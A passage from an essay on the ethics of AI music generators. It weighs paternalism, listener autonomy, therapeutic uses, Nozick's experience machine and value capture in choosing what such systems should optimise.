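Kleinberg and colleagues favor the reflective self, but it isn't always right. People sometimes make plans out of guilt or to please someone else. A student who meant to revise until midnight and listened to music instead may be glad of it years later. Altman seems to share this worry. He wrote that if users "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it, because it didn't want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

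Most of the objectives in the table rely on the listener's own ratings, plans and limits, so they don't impose anyone else's taste. Paternalism becomes a serious objection when a company or government refuses something to an adult who understands it and still wants it. If a listener knows that P will become less appealing and its sessions longer, and asks for it anyway, the case for refusing is weak unless she has tried to stop and can't.

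Protecting the listener doesn't require milder music, either. If she used P for the first seven sessions and then switched to Q, her average rating for the month would be 71.9, higher than with either generator alone. This assumes that Q would seem no duller after a week of P. Adults seek out overwhelming experiences at operas and raves, and nearly all return to ordinary life afterward. An objective that lowered the peak rating would take away something people value without preventing sessions that are too frequent or too long.

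Therapeutic use is a further reason not to apply one standard to everyone. A man with insomnia might play generated music every night, wanting it more each week but enjoying it no more than before. The proposed test would treat this pattern as a warning sign, even if he was sleeping well for the first time in years. For him, the objective should be sleep, and the test should measure whether the music still helps. A person with dementia may be unable to rate the music or set limits, so carers would have to judge its effects from the person's behavior and mood.

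### Whether pleasure should be the target

Some philosophers would reject pleasure as the goal, however carefully a developer measured it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. Similarly, a listener might care that a real person wrote a song out of grief, or that she herself had learned to play it, even if a generated song gave her more pleasure.

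An evening with a generator doesn't replace the rest of a person's life, so Nozick's argument is weaker against it than against a lifetime in his experience machine. The argument is stronger if generated music replaces playing in a band or going to concerts with friends. Critics of the thought experiment also argue that people refuse to enter the machine partly because they prefer the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

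The problem that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture" also affects delayed ratings and personal goals. It occurs when people adopt a simplified, usually numerical, version of their own values from an institution or technology. Someone who starts walking for her health, for example, might end up caring mainly about her step count. A listener who scores every song out of 100 might similarly begin to listen for whatever earns a high score. She could lose patience with a lament meant to hurt, or with a difficult piece she would have loved on the tenth hearing.

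A company could reduce this risk by asking for ratings less often, and by letting listeners describe in their own words what they want from music and revise the description later. One person might write that she wants company while she cooks, and another that he wants to understand Bartók. A language model could turn each description into instructions for the generator. But success would then mean something different for each listener, so an auditor would find it much harder to compare generators.
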